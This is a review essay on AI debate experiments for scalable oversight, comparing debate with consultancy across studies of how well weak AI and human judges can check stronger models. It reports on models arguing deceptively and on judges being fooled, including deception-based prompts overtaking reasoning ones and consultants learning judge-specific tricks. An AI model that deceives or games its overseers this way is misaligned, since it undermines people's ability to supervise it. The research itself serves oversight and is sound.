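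Michael said in his talk on this work that their AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time, which made it far too easy to exploit. A judge that believes 90% of consultants and is right 54% of the time must believe 94% of the honest ones and 86% of the dishonest ones. A more persuasive consultant could therefore gain at most 6 points when it is honest, but up to 14 when it is lying. In its review of this work, *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 study of scalable oversight, also attributes the loss of accuracy to judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants.

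The decline may still extend to human judges. As consultants, the two weaker models persuaded people much less than GPT-4-Turbo did, and people's accuracy with the weaker models differed less between honest and dishonest consultants.

### Training debaters to win

Training a model to write new arguments may not have the same effect as selecting among its existing ones. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, first on transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4 models and then through self-play, in which it debated itself. At each of its turns, the model wrote two versions of a speech. The debate continued from both, and the judge's final confidence determined each version's score. Training then made the model more likely to write speeches like the higher-scoring one.

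The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, partly to make it less agreeable. Before this training, it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time. If the researchers had trained debaters against that earlier version, the consultancy results would mostly have reflected its tendency to agree.

During self-play, the debater's win rate against earlier and later versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, while judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by about 4 percentage points. The accuracy gain was small relative to the increase in win rate, but highly statistically significant. Before self-play, the debater had been free to choose which answer to defend on each question. Accuracy rose both where it had chosen the right answer and where it had chosen the wrong one.

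Consultants also became more persuasive with training. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time at the end, but its accuracy showed no clear trend. The steep decline in accuracy that Khan and colleagues had found did not reappear with this less agreeable judge. However, these consultants were much less convincing than those in the earlier study, so accuracy might still decline with stronger ones.

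Training changed how the models argued. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants seem to have learned more tricks specific to the original judge than debaters did.

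### Does an opponent make the difference?

Debate gives the judge two sides to compare and lets each side attack the other, while ordinary consultancy does neither. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues added two kinds of consultancy that fall between ordinary consultancy and debate. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees what the other writes.

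Averaged over all stages of training, judges' accuracy was 68% in ordinary consultancy, 72% in ensembled consultancy, 75% in double consultancy and 77% in debate. Double consultancy, in which the speakers could not respond to each other, therefore kept 7 points of debate's 9-point lead over ordinary consultancy. The researchers found little sign that rebuttal affected the verdicts, even though it is central to the original case for debate.

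The same New York University group had earlier run single-turn debates with 16 debaters built from Llama 2 and Mixtral, two older open models. Judges were again more accurate with more skilled debaters, but accuracy rose almost as much in double consultancy. Accuracy could therefore rise with debater skill even when the models were not trained to compete and could not reply to each other.

The later study by Arnesen and colleagues found no significant rise in judge accuracy for any kind of consultancy. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier debaters varied in base model as well as training method. A better base model can choose better evidence even without an opponent. The later experiment followed a single model through training, so its improvements depended on what that training rewarded. Only debate training rewarded speeches that held up against an opposing case.

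This leaves some doubt about what caused the trend Khan and colleagues found, because their debaters also came from different base models. Their only one-sided comparison was ordinary consultancy. If they had included double consultancy, accuracy might have risen there too.

### Better models or better selection?

The base model was the strongest indicator of a debater's persuasiveness. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, all five versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo finished at the bottom of the tournament. Even when GPT-3.5-Turbo had 16 attempts at each argument and Claude 2.1 had only one, GPT-3.5-Turbo won just 42% of their debates.

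Selection could make up for a smaller difference between models. Claude 2.1 finished fourth when its best of 16 attempts was used, while GPT-4-Turbo with a single attempt finished eleventh. But GPT-4-Turbo gained almost nothing from 32 attempts instead of 16. Researchers who compared only those two versions would have had almost no difference in skill to study, and would probably have concluded that persuasiveness didn't affect accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among GPT-4-level debaters.

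The trend also depended on which model selected the arguments. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base, which isn't trained to follow instructions, as the scoring model, the judge became less accurate and the link between skill and accuracy weakened. GPT-4-Base presumably rated arguments differently than the GPT-4-Turbo judge would have. Best-of-N therefore helps only to the extent that the scoring model can predict what will convince the judge.

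The effect of debater skill also depends on the task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested a wider range of questions. Questions about a text are unusual in that software can instantly check quotations, which makes lying harder. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need their own forms of checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Stronger models may also make true claims that are hard to confirm with any such evidence.

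### Is the advantage due to truth or to honesty training?

Every debater in the tournament had training that encouraged honesty. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive. A model that argued as readily for false claims as for true ones might have a smaller difference between R and W, in which case its greater skill would help the judge less.

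A debater's own opinion may also affect how persuasive it is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They first asked each model for its view several times in different words, and discarded questions on which any model was inconsistent. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, in both debate and consultancy.

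If this also applies to factual questions, the right answer has an advantage partly because the debater believes it. A stronger model would then help the judge because it is more often right, but it could mislead the judge when it is wrong. However, when Carro and colleagues had another model compare arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as higher in quality. The answers that debaters believed were therefore not more persuasive simply because the arguments for them were better.

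Debates run by Arnesen and colleagues suggest that belief is not the whole explanation. Before self-play, their debater chose to defend the right answer on 66% of questions. On those questions, judges of its debates were right 82.5% of the time, averaged over training. On the others, they were still right 65.7% of the time, well above chance. The model's choice is only a rough measure of its belief, because the researchers had trained it to defend answers, not to choose them.

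### Tests with newer models

In the closest later test, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of hidden stories with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They improved the debaters' instructions, or prompts, instead of the models themselves. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, including appeals to reason, to authority and to emotion. For 20 generations, they ran a tournament, generally discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and had a model write variations on the rest.

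In a test of the 7-billion-parameter model on 10 questions, prompts with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89. This agrees with the 2024 result but is weak support for it, because the test used so few questions and the researchers deliberately kept one family of prompts bad. Some of the correlation may therefore show only that judges learn little from bad debaters.

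Reedi and colleagues selected some prompts for winning and others for helping the judge reach the right answer, with the same debate rules for both. On new questions, the prompts selected for winning did as well as the others or better. In one run with 100 questions, however, prompts based on deception overtook those based on reasoning, which had led for most of the run, in the last two generations.

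Newer experiments that did not vary the debaters' skill have also found that judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that when people judged claims about COVID-19, their accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. With consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Unlike judges reading about an unfamiliar story, these people already had opinions about the subject, so debate could help even when judges did not start from a guess.

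The AI judge in the 2024 experiment was guessing before debate, but newer AI judges are sometimes already accurate and have much less to gain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after debate from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. None of these newer studies repeats the full 20-debater tournament with frontier models, so it is unknown whether the honest side's advantage has kept growing since GPT-4-Turbo.

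## Does the benefit survive when the judge sees the same evidence?

In most of the experiments that found a benefit from debate, the judge could not see the text. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both this setting and one where the judge saw the same evidence as the debaters. Debate helped most judges who could not see the text, but gave little or no help to those who could see everything. Two years later, Elasky and colleagues found large gains with some newer models even when the judge could see the evidence, but they had also changed the rules of debate.

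### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave every question two possible answers. In three collections, only the debaters could read the accompanying text: stories (QuALITY), Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), or expert explanations of very hard science questions (GPQA). In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw: grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge, and the GPQA questions without the explanations. The ninth had college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see.

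Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, and one of four models judged. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were roughly equal, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the strongest. The table compares each judge's accuracy on the text-only questions after a debate with its accuracy when answering directly.

| Judge | Hidden text | Visible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
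| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

In a study with only one of these judges, debate would have looked useless or harmful if the judge were Gemma 7B, and helpful in both settings if it were GPT-3.5. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges when the evidence is visible, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. One of these two judges showed a small gain from debate, and the other's result could be due to chance. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

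Debate did beat ordinary consultancy in both settings. But on the hidden-text questions, every judge did best when it simply read the text.

When the judge could see the evidence, it seems to have limited accuracy more than the debaters did. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 about formal logic and 12 about common misconceptions. In formal logic, 11 of the 12 mistakes were the judge's own reasoning errors, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Six of the 12 questions about misconceptions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing the reading that suited its answer. Weak arguments from the honest debater explained only three of the 24 mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' debates, where the judge could not see the text, most mistakes involved quotations the honest debater had chosen badly.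 A better debater could have avoided many of those mistakes, but it would help less when the judge misses a correct objection that the debater has already made.

This may be why stronger debaters helped less than earlier work had suggested. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4, using one-round debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. On hidden-text questions, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On visible-evidence questions, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended right answers, but on visible-evidence questions this advantage did not clearly grow with their overall rating, as it had in Khan and colleagues' experiments. If the advantage doesn't grow, there is no reason to expect more persuasive debaters to make the judge more accurate.

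Debate looked more useful when one AI could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. When judges could see the evidence, these two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy about the same under both protocols. But if the judge's verdicts will be used to train the AI, catching its mistakes may matter more than overall accuracy.

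### Teaching judges to read debates

Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges lacked practice at weighing opposing arguments, because developers train and test models mainly on answering questions. The blog post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* describes an attempt to give judges that practice. The experimenters used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions on subjects such as law, chemistry and history, and kept only the right answer and the most plausible wrong one for each question. They trained each judge on 500 debates with the correct answers, then tested it on 1,000 others. Like Radhakrishnan, they also trained "blind" judges on the same questions without debates.

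| Debaters | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind judge) | 69.20% | 73.00% | 79.80% |
| Copies of the judge's base model | 69.75% | 77.65% | 82.85% (gain not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% | As above |
| GPT-4o with best-of-4 | 75.20% | 79.75% | Not tested |

With GPT-4o debaters, the two weaker judges gained between 4 and 7 points, which the post summarises as 5 to 6. Without training, GPT-3.5 never did better after a debate than the blind judge did alone, whichever model was debating. The blind judge had an advantage in that comparison because it had been trained, but the experimenters also report that untrained judges gained nothing from debate on questions of this kind. Training judges on a few hundred examples therefore turned no gain into a gain, even though the models were no stronger.

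Debater strength also mattered, at least for the weakest judge. GPT-3.5 gained half a point from debates between copies of its own base model and 4 points from debates between copies of GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debates between copies of its own base model, and only 1.6 more when the debaters were copies of GPT-4o. When the experimenters trained judges on debates by models of mixed skill, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, debate stopped helping. They suspected that the judges had learned to ignore the debates.

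The trained GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. A commenter pointed out that this judge had been trained on GPT-4o's debates, so it might have been less accurate with weaker models merely because their arguments differed from those in its training. The post's author replied that an untrained judge gave the debaters roughly the same ratings. That makes the ratings more credible, but it doesn't rule out the commenter's explanation for the difference in accuracy.

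### A critic that is free to agree

Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' study, wanted someone to run visible-evidence debates between copies of GPT-5, once it existed, with GPT-4 as judge, on questions that GPT-5 answered much better than GPT-4. If GPT-4 did no better after the debates than alone, he said, that would be "an update against debate for me". Valentine had earlier tried using GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Where the judge was already accurate, the debates mostly added noise, and where it was not, the debaters were too weak to make valid arguments.

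Elasky and colleagues used different models, but some of their pairs had the kind of gap Valentine asked for. Their critic was a copy of the proposer and could agree with the proposed solution. After two rounds of speeches, the judge marked the solution right or wrong. They mainly compared this setup with open consultancy.

They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule behind example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The table gives the macro-F1 scores of the five pairs, with gains over consultancy in points and 95% intervals in brackets. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

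| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
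| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three pairs and made no detectable difference to two, although the experiment could easily have missed gains smaller than 3 to 5 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the full range of gains is 7 to 16 points. Both logic pairs also did better with debate than when the judge saw only the puzzle and the proposed answer. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.719 to 0.906. By Valentine's test this counts in favour of debate, though marking one proposed answer is a different task from answering the question.

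Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because a judge who hears only the proposer tends to agree with it. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who always agrees is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, the average of an F1 of 0.756 for the verdict "right" and 0 for the verdict "wrong", which this judge never gives.

In the three pairs that benefited, debate helped mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. The share accepted was between 7.3 and 10 points lower than with consultancy, while the share of right answers rejected hardly changed. Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many right answers when it saw only the answer. Adding the critic's first message raised the share of right answers it accepted by 33.3 points, but also raised the share of wrong answers it accepted by 8.5 points.

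The speeches that followed the critic's first message made no measurable difference. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen judges two independent consultants instead of one, the larger judge did not significantly improve and the smaller one got worse.

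The choice of problems also mattered. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate seemed to do great harm. Judges accepted 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests, and an automated review found problems with 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series that included both its first and last day, but its tests required a series one day shorter. Both debaters gave the sensible answer and the judge accepted it, but the tests marked all three wrong, which stronger models would not have prevented.

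### When did the critic help?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and this was true for the debater models in all five pairs. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but told right answers from wrong ones 76% to 91% of the time. This advantage may help make a critic useful, but it can't explain why only three of the pairs benefited.

The critic's advantage over the judge fits the results better. Elasky and colleagues measured the critic's macro-F1 at deciding whether to agree with the answer, and compared it with the judge's macro-F1 when the judge saw only the problem and the answer. The critic was 0.7 points ahead in the smaller Qwen pair and slightly behind in the gpt-oss pair, so those judges had little or nothing to gain by copying it. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, which implies that those critics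 scored at least 12 points higher than their judges did alone.

The judges also behaved differently. Elasky and colleagues sampled correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of summarising what others had said. The table gives these verification rates.

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
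| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The fall for gpt-oss-20B is far larger than the margin of error on each rate, which is 10 to 13 points. This judge usually checked the answer when there was no critic, but usually did not after a critic had commented.

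*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, gives an example of a critique that worked. The problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, s. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from a tree where every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. Without the critic, the judge tested the program on the sample inputs and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

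In another case, gpt-oss-120B correctly objected that a program failed on input 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks, but the row for 0 referred to a special case that the program did not contain, and the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. A judge can therefore appear to check an objection without doing so.

These experiments cannot show whether both conditions are necessary. In the three pairs with a benefit, the critic was better than the judge and the judge consistently checked the critic's claims, while in the other two neither was true. Testing the conditions separately would require a judge that checks the claims of a critic no better than itself, or one that only summarises the claims of a much better critic.

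Later figures also cast doubt on how much the checking achieves. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the group's June 2026 rewrite of the post, reports how judges did when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, whose judge showed signs of checking in 98% of its sampled verdicts, recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. For the smaller Qwen pair, whose judge checked much less, recall fell only from 0.775 to 0.522. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so not all of the drop is due to blind trust. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges are likely to be mostly "rubber stamping" a better classifier.

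### Is there a capability threshold?

According to the June version of the post, debate helps when the judge is "above a capabilities threshold". Others had made similar claims. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2024 study, wrote in an online comment that debate "doesn't work yet" and that model capability was a key bottleneck, possibly the only one. Valentine thought a judge had to be about as capable as GPT-4, but later results don't support a minimum that high. GPT-3.5 gained from hidden-text debates in Kenton and colleagues' study, and from visible-evidence debates once it had been trained to judge them.

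The three programming pairs are consistent with a threshold. The judges that solved 52% and 59% of the problems alone did not benefit, and the one that solved 65.2% did. But with only three judges, this pattern could be due to chance or some other difference between the models. The two logic judges solved far fewer of their problems (12.5% and 28.8%) and still benefited, so if there is a threshold, it isn't a fixed percentage of problems the judge can solve.

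Model strength is also confounded with the task, because the Gemini and Opus models worked only on the logic puzzles and the others only on programming. Frontier models may use criticism better, or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles may be the kind of problem where criticism helps. Testing this would require running the Gemini pair on the programming problems and the smaller Qwen pair on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their five pairs do not clearly separate the critic's advantage from general capability.

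The two programming judges that showed no benefit may not have been too weak. Given only the problem and the answer, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.789 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.729, while Qwen3.5-35B, the judge supposedly above the threshold, scored 0.661. These scores are not strictly comparable because each judge marked answers by a different model. Still, gpt-oss-20B may have gained nothing because its critic's comments added no useful information.

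In the study's cleanest test of model strength, Elasky and colleagues kept all the answers and speeches from the larger Qwen pair and changed only the judge, from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debater.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and first critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
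| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one in consultancy, where there is no critic, but no better in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3.

The judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and check the solution independently, and Qwen3.5-35B sometimes invented faulty counterexamples as a result. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, Qwen's scores without a critic rose by more than 8 points, while its scores with one hardly changed. Debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points, so about half of the original gain for this pair came from instructions that made the judge worse on its own. With both the simpler instructions and the stronger judge, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. However, the simpler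 instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed.

These results suggest that the benefit rises and then falls as the judge improves, because a judge that is too weak can't use the critique and one as good as the critic doesn't need it. The fall is well supported for the larger Qwen pair, where only the judge changed. The rise is not well supported. Elasky and colleagues tried to test it by replacing Qwen3-4B with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, but they discarded the results because the new judge so often got stuck repeating itself.

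In each of the five pairs, the critic and judge also came from the same family of models. A commenter on the post suggested that models from the same family might understand each other better but share blind spots. A shared family isn't required for a benefit, since GPT-3.5 gained from debates between Gemini models in the 2024 experiments. Newer models don't guarantee a benefit, though. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found little or no gain over a lone judge in audits of research code.

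### Mathematics and the missing baseline

The June version of the post added about 740 mathematics problems, mostly from olympiads or in a similar style, and tested three of the pairs on them. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores.

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
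| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

With the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues count this pair among those that benefited because debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points. But consultancy, in which the judge hears the proposer defend its answer, had lowered the judge's score, and debate only brought it back to about the same level. With the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat the answer alone by only 4.9. With the smaller Qwen pair, full debate was 5 points worse than the answer alone.

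Compared with judging from the answer alone, debate helped in four of the eight combinations of models and task: the two logic pairs, and the larger Qwen pair in both programming and mathematics. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs gained almost nothing, or lost, in both subjects. These results fit a threshold better than the post's own count does, since that count has gpt-oss benefiting in mathematics but not in programming. However, the critic's advantage would explain them equally well.

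The mathematics results also have a weakness that Elasky and colleagues described in the earlier version of the post. They found models reaching correct final answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published in the previous few months. A critic that exposes such a step is right about the reasoning but may lead the judge to reject a correct answer. They concluded in that version that debate could not reliably supervise final answers in mathematics and suggested grading each step of the solution instead.

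### Is it still debate?

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, objected in a comment on the post that macro-F1 favours judges who give both verdicts about equally often, even if they are guessing. Suppose half of all answers are right and two judges guess at random, one accepting 50% of answers and the other 90%. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.40. Michael gave 0.18 for the second judge, which overstates the problem. Because consultancy makes judges agree with the consultant more often, it could score lower than debate even if judges learned just as much from it.

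Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect was real but small. In programming, the judge in the larger Qwen pair accepted 79% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. A judge that accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the bias explains about one point of the 14-point gap. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A judge that guesses at random scores zero on this measure, however often it accepts. Debate still beat consultancy in all five cases where they had reported a gain.

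Plain accuracy rose by less than macro-F1. The gains over consultancy were about 11 points for each pair in logic and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair in programming. In mathematics, they were 5 points for gpt-oss and 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair. All of these gains were statistically significant, but because they are measured against consultancy, they do not show that gpt-oss-20B would have done worse with the answer alone.

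Michael also objected that a critic who may agree is not an opponent. The set-up sounded to him like "a scaffolded grader", and he thought research on scalable oversight should test debaters who are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They plan to train models both in ordinary zero-sum debate and in their own version, where the proposer and critic compete for reward only when they disagree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

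The critic's freedom to agree also makes these results hard to compare with the 2024 results. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, one debater always argued for a wrong answer, so the judge always heard a disagreement and had to work out who was right. In the newer experiments, the critic's decision to agree or disagree is itself informative, and a judge can do well by copying it. To separate the effect of better models from that of the new rules, someone could have the 2026 models debate assigned answers, or let Gemini 1.5 Pro act as a critic that is free to agree.

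## Can weak AI judges stand in for human judges?

Most debate experiments now use only language models as judges, including those by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. People are slower and more expensive. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a person took about 11 minutes to judge one claim with AI help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyses 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

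Sometimes developers intend to use the AI judge itself, for example when an older model marks the work of its successor. If debate doesn't help that judge, the method has failed. More often, the AI judge stands in for a future person supervising a much more capable AI, and experimenters choose a small or old model because it is weak. But a small model may have weaknesses that people don't share, so debate could fail to help it and still help a person. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both AI and human judges, but newer studies have found differences between the two.

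### People and models judging the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* is by Carro, Mester and colleagues, who had earlier studied how debaters' beliefs affect their persuasiveness. In this paper, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. The debaters had no text to quote from, so their only advantage was knowing more about the subject and arguing better.

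One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unviable. Participants first said whether they thought anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between the two statements, read three rounds of debate and chose again. The debater defending the false statement had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed, while its opponent could bring up Concorde.

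Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The gain from debate looks large partly because that group happened to start so low, and 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. However, two other groups also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all 324 people, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The final accuracy is clearly better than chance, but the gain is 10 points rather than the 16 seen in the original group.

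Carro and colleagues also had five proprietary models judge the debates. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debate (p = .068) and after consultancy, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). The table shows how often each judge changed its answer, calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
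|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all three groups) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

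GPT-5.2 corrected a larger share of its mistakes than people did and almost never abandoned a right answer. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as theirs, because it had few mistakes to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected most of its mistakes, but its accuracy did not improve because it abandoned about as many right answers.

The comparison is rough because the questions GPT-5.2 gets wrong are probably harder than those people get wrong, and some of the percentages are based on very few answers. Even so, these figures don't show that the larger models are generally worse than people at learning from a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 looks worse, though, because it switched from right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as it did the reverse. Carro and colleagues also think the models' prior knowledge explains much of the difference from Khan and colleagues' experiment, where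 the AI judge started near chance.

### Small models and the order of arguments

Prior knowledge cannot explain the results for the three small open models. All three began with more correct answers than the people did, but still had room to improve. After debate, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Only Gemma's drop was statistically significant.

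The order of the arguments strongly influenced these models' judgments. Carro and colleagues showed them each debate twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. If the true side had always come first, debate would have appeared to raise Llama's accuracy by 9 points, and if it had always come second, debate would have appeared to lower it by 32 points.

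After a debate, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. It therefore chose the first argument about 70% of the time, whether that argument was true or false, so its verdicts depended far more on position than on truth. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order when tested for the same bias.

In a pilot that Mester reports in *Arguing for the Truth?*, an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed as a judge in a more basic way. It judged debates between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 questions. In six debates, the judge gave "True" as the answer but named the debater arguing for "False" as the winner, although its instructions ruled this out. In another, it gave a third answer that combined parts of the two it had to choose from.

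People make mistakes too, but there is little reason to expect an attentive person to make the same ones. If debate fails to help a judge like Gemma, that is good evidence against using Gemma as a judge, but weak evidence about whether debate would help people. Showing the judge each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues also did, stops the bias from favouring one side, but the judge still misses whatever it would have learned by weighing the arguments.

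### A threshold, a gap or neither?

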